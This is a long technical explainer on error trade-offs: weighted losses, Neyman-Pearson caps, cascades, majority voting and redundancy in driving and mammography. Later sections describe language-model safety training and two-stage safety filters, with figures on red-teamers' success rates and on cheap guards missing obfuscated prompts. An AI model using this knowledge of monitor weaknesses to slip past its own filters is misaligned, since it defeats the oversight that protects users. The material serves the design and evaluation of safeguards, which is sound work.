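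Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An ordinary loss treats misses and false alarms alike. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Classification using Ensemble Learning under Weighted Misclassification Loss*, use a weighted loss instead:

L = λM + (1 − λ)F

*M* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, *F* is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If *p* is the share of cases in which there is something to report, the average loss is:

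λ × *p* × miss rate + (1 − λ) × (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

With λ = 0.95, a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. This reverses the ranking of the two detectors in the earlier example of 100,000 radar alerts, 100 of which are for pedestrians. The detector with a 1% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate makes 1,000 errors, while the one that never reports a pedestrian makes 100. With this weighting, the totals become 1,018 and 1,900, so the first detector is better.

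The right weight for each error depends on the setting. Xu and colleagues apply their method to HIV treatment in places where laboratory tests are scarce, so clinics must predict from other signs whether a drug has stopped working. After a false alarm, the patient switches too early to a drug that costs more, may be more toxic, and leaves fewer options for later. After a miss, the patient stays on a failing drug while the virus becomes resistant. A clinic could reasonably give more weight to either error.

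*Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) describes how engineers can account for misclassification costs before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the mix of examples, for instance by keeping only one in 19 of the images without a pedestrian. During training, they can use a weighted loss. After training, they can change the model's threshold, the only option that avoids retraining when the costs change.

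### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector's score *q* is the true probability that a pedestrian is present. The expected cost of not braking is *q* times the cost of a miss, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm. Braking is therefore cheaper when *q* is above this threshold:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05. Costs can also vary by case. In Petrides and Verbeke's card fraud example, missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment. If a security check costs €5, the bank should check a €95 payment when the probability of fraud is above 5%, and a €495 payment when it is above 1%.

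Weighting the loss and moving the threshold lead to the same decisions if the model learns probabilities perfectly. If each pedestrian counts 19 times in training, a model that would otherwise learn the true probability *q* learns 19*q*/(19*q* + 1 − *q*) instead. This score passes 0.5 exactly when *q* passes 0.05. The methods differ only when the model learns imperfectly, as real models do. Weighting may then help, because training prioritizes the cases that matter for the chosen error.

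In practice, a model's scores are rarely true probabilities, so engineers usually choose the threshold from data. Xu and colleagues found that using the model's training data for this can produce a wrong estimate of the error and a worse threshold. They instead use cross-validation, which scores each example with a version of the model trained without it.

Gmail users, for example, mind losing a real email much more than deleting some spam. Google therefore set Gmail's filter to send only 0.05% of good emails to the spam folder and accepted letting 0.1% of spam through, according to Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*. Bursztein warns that each further reduction in one error causes a larger increase in the other.

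### Capping one error

Both methods above need a figure for how much worse one error is than the other. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend a cap when people cannot agree on such a figure, or find it morally unacceptable to weigh missed cancers against money. Neyman-Pearson classification, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, chooses the classifier φ that solves this problem:

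minimise false-alarm rate(φ) subject to miss rate(φ) ≤ α

Here α is the cap, such as 5%. Engineers can also cap the other error instead, as they would for a spam filter. In theory, the best classifier again uses a threshold. It divides the probability of seeing this input if a pedestrian is present by the probability of seeing it if not, and reports a pedestrian when the ratio is high enough. Neyman-Pearson classification therefore keeps the form of the classifier and changes how engineers set the threshold.

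An example in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) can be read as a spam filter. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for good emails and on 2 for spam, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the two kinds are equally common, a rule that minimises total errors blocks anything scoring above 1. If spam becomes twice as common as good email, that rule's threshold falls to 0.65, and the share of good emails it blocks rises from 15.9% to 25.7%. A rule that caps blocked good emails at 5% keeps its threshold at 1.65 in both cases, but it lets 36% of the spam through.

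### Why 59 examples

Setting the threshold so that the model misses 5% of the pedestrians in a sample does not reliably keep the true error rate under the cap, because the error rate in a sample is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this approach on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and the true error rate was above the cap in about half of them.

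Their alternative works with any model that outputs a score. For a cap on missed pedestrians, it runs as follows:

1. Set aside *n* pedestrian images and train the model on the rest of the data.
2. Score the held-out images and sort the scores.
3. Choose the highest threshold that still gives enough confidence in the cap.

If engineers set the threshold at the lowest held-out score, the third step requires at least 59 held-out pedestrians to cap the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence. Let *t* be the score that 5% of all pedestrians fall below. The true miss rate is above 5% only if the threshold is above *t*. This happens only if all *n* held-out pedestrians scored above *t*, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 0.051 for 58 pedestrians and 0.048 for 59.

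With more images, the threshold can be higher. If *k* held-out pedestrians score below it, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds the cap α is at most:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

Engineers choose the largest *k* for which this sum is at most 5%:

| Held-out pedestrians | Number that may score below the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
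| 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |

A detector with only 59 held-out images must accept all of them, however low the worst score is, so it may raise many false alarms. With 500 images, it can reject the 16 with the lowest scores. The minimum number of images rises as the cap gets stricter, to 299 for a cap of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the same figures as for failure-free tests in the first section.

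The held-out examples must come from the class whose error is capped, which is often the rare one. Tong, Xia and colleagues mention a set of 181 lung-cancer patients in which only 31 had the rarer type, too few for a 5% cap even if all 31 were held out. They avoid the minimum sample size by assuming that the measurements follow bell curves of the same shape, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Another option is to accept a looser cap. Tong, Feng and Li applied their rule to predictions of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets in 6,365 observations. They suggested capping missed onsets at 20%, with 90% confidence, if political scientists want a false-alarm rate of no more than 40%.

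*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to data arranged in several dimensions. The paper's default is a 10% cap with 90% confidence, which needs only 22 examples.

### What the guarantee loses when data shift

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent of each other and come from the same source as future cases. It still holds if only the proportion of each class changes, as the spam example showed, but it can fail if the cases within the capped class change. If good emails start to score half a point higher, the threshold of 1.65 blocks 12.5% of them instead of 5%.

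*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier can meet a cap on one kind of error on old data and exceed it on new data. The paper's method combines a large old data set with a small new one. Relevant old data improve both error rates, and if the old data aren't relevant, the result is about as good as using the new data alone. The method still requires labelled examples from the new setting, and with few of them the error may be well above the cap.

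Such shifts occur in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). On 115,973 past mammograms, the system found more cancers than the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. When the team ran it live at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. A guarantee calculated on held-out data is therefore temporary, and engineers have to recalculate it with recent examples.

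### When a second model adds something

Two thresholds on one model give a graded response, but they can't separate two cases with the same score. If a camera-based detector gives 0.4 to both a pedestrian in dark clothes and a road sign, both fall on the same side of every threshold. A second detector with a thermal camera could tell them apart, because a person is warmer than a sign. Training the second detector on different data can also help, for example if the first detector's training data had no images of people in wheelchairs.

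The case for combining two models is weaker when they share the same inputs and training data and differ only in how heavily training penalizes each kind of error. If both learned the true probabilities, they would rank all images in the same order, and adding the second model would be equivalent to setting a second threshold on the first. Any further benefit must come from the models learning those probabilities imperfectly in different ways. Those differences are hard to predict, and both models may still fail on the same images.

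Models can also be split by type of case. Bursztein recommends separate models for different kinds of attack on online accounts, because specialised models tend to be more accurate and easier to train. They also make it easier to explain why an action was blocked, since each model corresponds to one type of attack.

### Two models in breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of a system with two separately trained models. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall her for more tests.

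The AI system, made by the company Vara, added two functions. "Normal triaging" marks scans that are very unlikely to show cancer. The "safety net" looks for scans that very probably do. It shows a warning and the suspicious region only after a radiologist has judged such a scan to be clear. The radiologist can accept or reject the warning.

Vara uses different neural networks for triaging and for the safety net, rather than two thresholds on one network. It optimised the triaging model to miss few cancers and the safety-net model to raise few false alarms. It then set a threshold for each on separate past data, aiming to mark about 60% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious.

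| Per 1,000 women, after adjustment | With AI | Without AI | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net showed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one warning in 11 led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologist had initially missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these. The outcome of the rejected warnings will be clear only after several years of follow-up.

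Across both groups, the triaging model marked 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers as normal, a miss rate of 1.6%. This rate leaves out cancers that nobody found, and it may also be too low if the mark made radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans marked as normal in the AI group, and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group without AI. The numbers are small, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about letting the model clear scans alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that doing so would cut the reading work by 57% and still find 16.7% more cancers than reading without AI.

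Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, rather than having it assigned at random. Some used it mainly for scans already marked as normal, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Before statistical adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher, so much of the 17.6% increase depends on that adjustment. Further checks supported the adjustment, including one that replaced the AI with a placebo and found almost no effect. Several of the researchers work for Vara. Part of the increase is also early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm.

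Vara's two networks take the same kind of images as input, with no extra sensor. PRAIM did not compare them with a single network that had two thresholds. The study is therefore good evidence for treating the clearest cases at each end differently, but it does not show that separate training was necessary.

### Letting the model abstain

About 39% of the scans in PRAIM's AI group got neither a normal mark nor a safety-net flag, and radiologists read these without the AI's help. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach "decision referral". It is a form of the reject option from the first section, where a model gives no answer in doubtful cases.

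The calculation that sets the threshold can also determine when the model should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 19 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for handing the case to a person. At probability *q*, answering no has an expected penalty of 19*q*, so it is better than abstaining if *q* is below 0.026. Answering yes has an expected penalty of 1 − *q*, so it is better than abstaining if *q* is above 0.5. Between 0.026 and 0.5, abstaining has the lowest expected penalty. The cutoff for answering no is low because the penalty for a miss is high.

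This calculation again assumes that the scores are reliable. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of rejecting doubtful answers, including on attacks or faults absent from the training data. Some of the classifiers rejected any answer with confidence below 80%. Others used a second model to check whether the input was suspicious.

| Task and classifier | Check | Errors before | Errors after | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong |
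|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | Confidence | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 29.7% |
| Network attacks, random forest | Confidence and input | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Confidence | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Equipment faults, random forest | Input | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.6% |

For network attacks, the confidence check was almost useless with the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, because the forest's confidence scores were high even for wrong answers. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, the same 80% limit removed most errors but also most answers. Adding the input check to the random forest cut errors by four fifths, but more than half of the rejected answers were correct, so the share of cases answered correctly fell from 87.7% to 75.2%.

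The input check worked almost ideally on the equipment faults, rejecting nearly all the wrong answers and almost no correct ones. Khokhar and colleagues conclude that input checks work well only when unfamiliar inputs are easy to distinguish from familiar ones. Abstention also helps only if a person or fallback system can handle the rejected cases in time, which is easier in breast screening than in emergency braking.

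### Correcting severe errors after the fact

Engineers can also train extra models to find and change a particular kind of wrong answer. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) do this for image classifiers that choose among several classes. They distinguish mild errors, such as confusing two types of benign skin lesion, from severe ones, such as confusing a benign lesion with a malignant one.

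The original classifier stays unchanged and outputs a probability for each class. A second model uses these probabilities to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, a third model predicts whether the error is mild or severe. If the third model predicts a severe error, the system switches to the most probable class in the opposite group, for example from the most probable benign class to the most probable malignant one. The extra steps take 0.1 milliseconds per image.

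| | Severe errors | Harmless called cancerous | Cancerous called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, before | 220 | 153 | 67 |
| Skin lesions, after | 145 | 75 | 70 |
| Prostate tissue, before | 191 | 55 | 136 |
| Prostate tissue, after | 167 | 52 | 115 |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report a 34.1% reduction in dangerous errors on the skin lesions. The system avoided 78 false alarms but missed three more cancers, so it does more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The prostate results are better, with 21 fewer missed cancers and three fewer false alarms.

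"Severe" is therefore still too broad for a single-metric model in medicine, because it combines two errors with very different consequences. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates list cost-sensitive training as future work. Their extra models also receive only the first classifier's probabilities, not the image, so they cannot recover image details that those probabilities do not reflect. An ordinary classifier trained directly to separate benign from malignant skin lesions was right in 89.4% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the three-model system, a difference of about 15 images out of 1,512.

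### More than two kinds of error

Caps can apply to several errors at once. Tong, Feng and Li describe a test that sorts patients into dangerous cancer, less dangerous cancer and no cancer, with a separate cap on the misses for each type of cancer. Each cap needs its own held-out patients. If engineers want 95% confidence that both 5% caps hold, they can allow each cap a 2.5% chance of failing, which raises the minimum from 59 to 72 held-out patients with each type of cancer.

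Language models have a less clear-cut version of the same problem, because a reply can be unhelpful, false or dangerous. Developers commonly train them with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements to score replies. The language model then learns to produce replies with high scores. A single reward model combines every quality into one number, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous question might still score well.

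Some developers have therefore split the reward model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During training, a written rule selected the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a constraint instead. People judged the helpfulness and harmfulness of replies separately. A reward model *R* learned from the first set of judgements and a cost model *C* from the second, with positive costs for harmful replies and negative costs for safe ones. The language model then learned to solve this problem:

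maximise the average of *R* subject to average of *C* ≤ 0

This has the same form as Neyman-Pearson classification, which optimises one measure while capping another. Training maximises *R* − λ*C*, raising the weight λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight in advance. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies in the team's tests had fallen from about 53% to 2.5%.

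The constraint limits only the average cost. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model meets the limit despite one very harmful reply. The costs also come from a learned cost model, so if it wrongly scores a reply as safe, training treats that reply as safe.

Later methods kept the separate goals but simplified the training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best λ first and then trains the language model once. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) trains for one goal and then for the other. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) divides safety into many narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refusal is judgemental. A language model answers these questions,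 and the method adds a weighted sum of the answers to the helpfulness score.

All these methods use the separate models only during training. Users get replies from a single language model that has learned a compromise between the goals, and changing that compromise requires retraining. A developer could also keep using the cost model after training to filter finished replies. The filter's threshold would be easy to change, and the held-out rule could cap the share of harmful replies it misses. But that cap would hold only for replies similar to the held-out ones, and attackers deliberately look for prompts that produce different replies.

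## Rules for combining several models

A system with several single-metric models needs a written rule that turns their outputs into one action. Depending on the rule, combining the models can reduce misses, false alarms or both.

### Either, both or a majority

Suppose each detector in a car misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases without one. Suppose also that the detectors fail independently, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Three common rules then work out as follows:

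- Either of two: the car brakes if at least one detector reports a pedestrian. It misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25%. It avoids a false alarm only if both detectors stay silent, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.
- Both of two: the car brakes only if both detectors report a pedestrian. The same calculation now gives 9.75% misses and 0.25% false alarms.
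- Two of three: the car brakes if a majority of three detectors report a pedestrian. It misses one if exactly two detectors do (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%) or if all three do (0.05³ = 0.0125%), a total of 0.725%. The false-alarm rate is also 0.725%.

The last two columns below apply these rates to the first section's example of 100,000 radar alerts, 100 of which are for pedestrians.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
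|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 0.25 | 9,740 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.25% | 9.75 | 250 |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% | 0.7 | 724 |

If both error rates of every detector are *p*, the either and both rules each give one kind of error at rate *p*² and the other at rate 2*p* − *p*². These rates add up to 2*p*, as they do for a single detector, so the two rules only shift error from one kind to the other. The majority rule gives each kind of error at rate 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

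The majority rule still isn't the best choice everywhere. Pedestrians are so rare among the radar alerts that requiring both detectors to agree does less total harm unless a miss is at least 53 times as bad as a false alarm. The either rule beats the majority rule only if a miss is about 19,000 times as bad. The either rule also raises the false-alarm rate further when there are three sensors. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, has said that braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a need triples unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*.

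The graded response from the first section combines the either and both rules by braking hard if both detectors report a pedestrian and gently if only one does. With the rates above, only 0.25% of pedestrians get no response, and 0.25% of other alerts cause hard braking. But 9.5% of each group get gentle braking, which may be too weak for a real pedestrian.

The either and both rules are more useful when the models are tuned to avoid one kind of error. Suppose each of two detectors misses only 1% of pedestrians but raises false alarms in 20% of other cases. Requiring both to agree gives 1.99% misses and 4% false alarms, each below the balanced detector's 5%. The both rule therefore suits models that rarely miss, and the either rule suits models that rarely raise false alarms, because each rule reduces the kind of error that the tuning left high.

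All these gains depend on the models failing independently. If three detectors with a 5% miss rate fail on exactly the same pedestrians, a majority vote also misses 5%. Partial overlap also reduces the gain. If all three miss the same 2% of pedestrians and miss another 3% each independently, the vote misses 2.3%, about three times the rate for fully independent failures. The vote can also do worse than a single detector. If every missed pedestrian is missed by exactly two of the three detectors, the vote misses 7.5%.

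### Cascades

A cascade runs its models in sequence, and each model receives only the cases the previous one passed on. Suppose 1,000 of a million cases are positive, meaning there is something to report. The first stage has 99% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The second has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on the cases that reach it.

| | Cases received | Positives found | False alarms | Recall so far | Precision |
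|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000,000 | 990 | 49,950 | 99% | 1.9% |
| Second stage | 50,940 | about 941 | about 500 | 94.05% | 65% |

A cascade labels a case positive only if both stages flag it, so it gives the same answers as the both rule. It takes less compute, though, because the second model runs on only about 5% of the cases. If the second model takes 20 times as much compute per case as the first, the cascade takes about a tenth as much as running the second model on everything. The second model would also do much worse alone, because with the same 1% false-alarm rate on all cases, it would raise 9,990 false alarms and have a precision of 9%.

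No later stage can recover a positive that the first stage rejects, so engineers set the first stage's threshold low and rely on the second stage to filter out most of the false alarms.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language-model tools that test computer systems for security holes, gives a compact formula for the precision of a two-stage cascade:

precision = ΩΛ₁Λ₂ / (1 + ΩΛ₁Λ₂)

Here Ω is the ratio of positive to negative cases, and each Λ is a stage's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. In the example, Ω is 1/999, Λ₁ is 19.8 and Λ₂ is 95, which again gives 65%.

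The multiplication is valid only if the stages err independently. Suppose the second model repeats the first model's answer in one case out of ten. Every case it receives has already had a yes from the first model, so its false-alarm rate on these cases rises from 1% to 10.9%, and the final precision falls from 65% to 15%. If it always repeats the first answer, precision stays at the first model's 1.9%. *Agentic Security* warns that two stages using the same language model with different prompts are likely to make the same errors, so the second stage adds latency without acting as a separate detector.

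### A two-stage filter for a language model

Anthropic has tested a cascade on real traffic to its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for dangerous information about weapons in conversations. The filter began as a single large classifier that read every exchange. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own test data. The larger classifier makes the final decision on flagged exchanges, so a false alarm from the smaller one only uses extra computing time.

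About 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. The small classifier uses roughly a third as much computing per exchange as the large one, but it has to read everything, so it accounts for about 77% of the total. The original single classifier needed 5.4 times as much computing as the two-stage system. A newer version of the large classifier alone cut computing by a factor of three, so the rest of the redesign cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

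The first stage used most of the computing, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very small classifier whose inputs are numbers the guarded language model has already calculated while writing its reply. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. This version needs over 40 times less computing than the original single classifier.

The team measured the filter's flag rate in a shadow deployment, where the filter runs on real traffic but does not act on it. The filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, while the previous generation of classifiers had refused 0.38%. These figures include any correct flags, so the filter raised false alarms on at most 0.05% of traffic. The miss rate cannot be calculated from them because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges the traffic contained.

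Hired attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without the probe, and two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. Both rates are about 0.009 per thousand attempts, which suggests that the small first stage did not noticeably increase misses, although seven weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison.

A first stage can also make the final decision in clear cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this design at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides requests that score above its upper threshold or below its lower one, and those in between go to a language model. Decision referral in breast screening works the same way, except that the unclear cases go to a person.

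Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, but these cascade results come from test data.

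This design depends on the first model being unsure when it is wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a test on obfuscated prompts in which a cheap first classifier was often confidently wrong and so sent too few prompts to the second stage. When it sent on only prompts scoring within 0.05 of its threshold, 3.6% reached the second stage, and the cascade found about 21% of all the prompts it should have flagged. With a margin of 0.25, 20% reached the second stage and the cascade found about 35%. These recall figures are derived from the published precision and F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The wider margin helped but reduced the saving, and the cascade still missed most of the prompts it should have flagged.

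### Answers that are not yes or no

A majority vote only works when answers can match exactly. Braking is a yes-or-no decision, so at least two of three detectors always agree. The car's lane, however, is a curve, and three models will almost never predict exactly the same one.

Averaging the curves can be dangerous because if one model follows the left branch of a fork and another follows the right, the average leads into the barrier between them. Engineers could instead treat two curves as equal if they stay within 30 cm of each other. This leaves the car without an answer when all three differ by more than that. It is also possible for curve A to match B and B to match C when A does not match C.

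The lane's shape matters for safety because it determines which other vehicles are in the car's path, and so which distances the RSS rules require. Mobileye therefore generalises the majority vote with a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. It has three subsystems:

- The Primary proposes an answer, such as the shape of the lane.
- The Guardian checks whether the Primary's answer is valid. It does not need to propose one itself.
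- The Fallback proposes its own answer.

If the Guardian accepts the Primary's output, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the Fallback's output. The outputs don't have to match exactly, because the Guardian only accepts or rejects the Primary's output.

When the decision is whether to brake, this procedure is equivalent to a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the lidar the Fallback. If the camera and the radar agree, they form a majority and the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them.

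Other companies use or propose similar designs. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes Kopetz's proposal, which has primary, monitoring, fallback and decision subsystems. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Its main channel uses all the sensors together. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the car switches to a safe fallback path if it breaks the safety limits calculated from at least two individual sensors.

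### Why two parts have to fail

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each part fails independently with probability at most ε, the whole system's error is of order ε². The exact bound is easy to derive. The Primary or the Fallback fails if its answer is wrong, and the Guardian fails if it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The system can then give a wrong answer in only three ways:

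1. The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its answer. Both have failed, which has a probability of at most ε².
2. The Primary is wrong, the Guardian correctly rejects its answer, and the Fallback is also wrong. The Primary and the Fallback have failed, again with a probability of at most ε².
3. The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects its answer and the Fallback is wrong. The Guardian and the Fallback have failed, with a probability of at most ε².

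The total is at most 3ε². If each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the system fails about three times in a million. When the parts have equal failure rates, the system's exact failure rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote, so parts with a 5% failure rate again give 0.725%.

The design resembles Simplex, with the Primary as the advanced controller, the Guardian as the decision module and the Fallback as the baseline controller. Unlike in the original Simplex, the Guardian and the Fallback can also be learned components that sometimes fail, so the design gives a probability that the car stays in the safe set rather than a proof.

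The Guardian's average failure rate can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the Primary and the Fallback are each wrong in 1% of cases, and the Guardian rejects 0.7% of the Primary's right answers but accepts 30% of its wrong ones. Because wrong answers are rare, the Guardian's overall failure rate is still just under 1%, and the bound would put the system's failure rate at no more than 0.03%. The actual rate is 0.31%, about ten times higher. The bound doesn't apply because the Guardian fails far more often when the Primary has failed. Engineers therefore have to test the Guardian separately on wrong answers, and collecting enough realistic ones may be difficult.

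An alternative is to feed all the sensors into one network and let training find the best combination. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue against this with an artificial problem in which three sensors each have an error rate of ε. Two show the answer directly, like a simplified radar and lidar. The third stands for the camera, and the network must multiply three inputs together to get its answer. Separately trained networks with a majority vote easily reach an error of order ε². A single network trained on all three sensors stays at an error of ε for 1/ε times as long as the camera task would take to learn by itself.

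With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 1,000 times as long. This is probably because the network quickly learns to use the easy sensors, and then learns to use the camera only from the rare cases where those sensors fail. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz built the problem to show this effect, so the result does not establish how much it affects real driving networks.

### From a billion examples to 100,000

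Combining separate subsystems could also reduce the amount of testing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an illustration with a camera, a lidar and a radar that vote on whether to brake. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one, and the last misses two. The estimated failure rate for each is the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two, so that a clean record does not count as a failure rate of zero. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the vote fails with this probability:

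*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the car only as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as many encounters.

The same paper's example of a vehicle that partly blocks the lane has a stricter target, a failure rate of 5 in 10 million. Showing this directly would take about two million trials without a failure. The situation occurs about once in 50 hours of driving, so collecting them on the road would take 100 million hours. With three equally good and independent channels, each would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,450. Showing that rate by the same method would take about 2,450 trials without a failure.

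Real sensors are unlikely to be perfectly independent, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a factor *c* in their 2017 paper on RSS. They assume that for any two subsystems:

probability that both fail ≤ *c* × (probability that one fails) × (probability that the other fails)

If *c* is 1, the subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would. If *c* is 10, they fail together at most ten times as often. The largest possible *c* for subsystems that each fail with probability *p* is 1/*p*, which means they always fail together.

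A majority vote of three subsystems misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it. Each of the three pairs has a joint miss probability of at most *cp*², so the vote's miss probability is at most 3*cp*². The same bound applies to ghosts, where the vote reports a danger that does not exist, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one such error in a billion hours. They claim that testing each subsystem separately reduces the data needed from about 10⁹ examples to about 10⁵. The table shows the calculation for several values of *c*, using 1/*p* as a rough measure of the data needed. By the rule of three, showing the rate with 95% confidence would take three times as much data.

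| *c* | Highest acceptable failure rate per subsystem | Hours of data per subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 77,000 hours | 77,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 245,000 hours | 245,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 775,000 hours | 775,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.4 million hours | 2.4 million |

The data needed grows only with the square root of *c*. Even if two subsystems fail together 1,000 times as often as independent ones would, testing them separately takes far less than a billion hours.

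Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the validation requirement at tens of thousands of hours per channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors early. The company now describes two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, and multiplies their miss probabilities to get the chance of missing an object. Multiplying the miss probabilities corresponds to the either rule, which roughly adds the channels' false-alarm rates, so each channel also needs a low false-alarm rate.

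All these savings depend on *c*, which the smaller data set cannot establish. To meet the target of one error in a billion hours, each pair of subsystems may fail together at most about once in six billion hours, whatever the value of *c*. If 100,000 hours of data contain no joint failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000 hours for the joint failure rate. That bound is higher than the failure rate allowed for a single subsystem when *c* is 1, so the data cannot rule out that the subsystems always fail together.

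The case for a small *c* must therefore come from knowledge of the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. These arguments are reasonable for some causes of failure, but they don't provide a value for *c*. The next section covers how often separate parts fail together in practice.

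## Why separate parts fail on the same cases

A second detector or a guard rail helps only when the first component fails, and whatever caused that failure may make the second component fail too. When several parts fail on the same case for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### What a correlation of 0.3 does

Suppose two detectors each miss a share *p* of pedestrians, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that the detectors always miss the same people. The probability that both miss a given pedestrian is:

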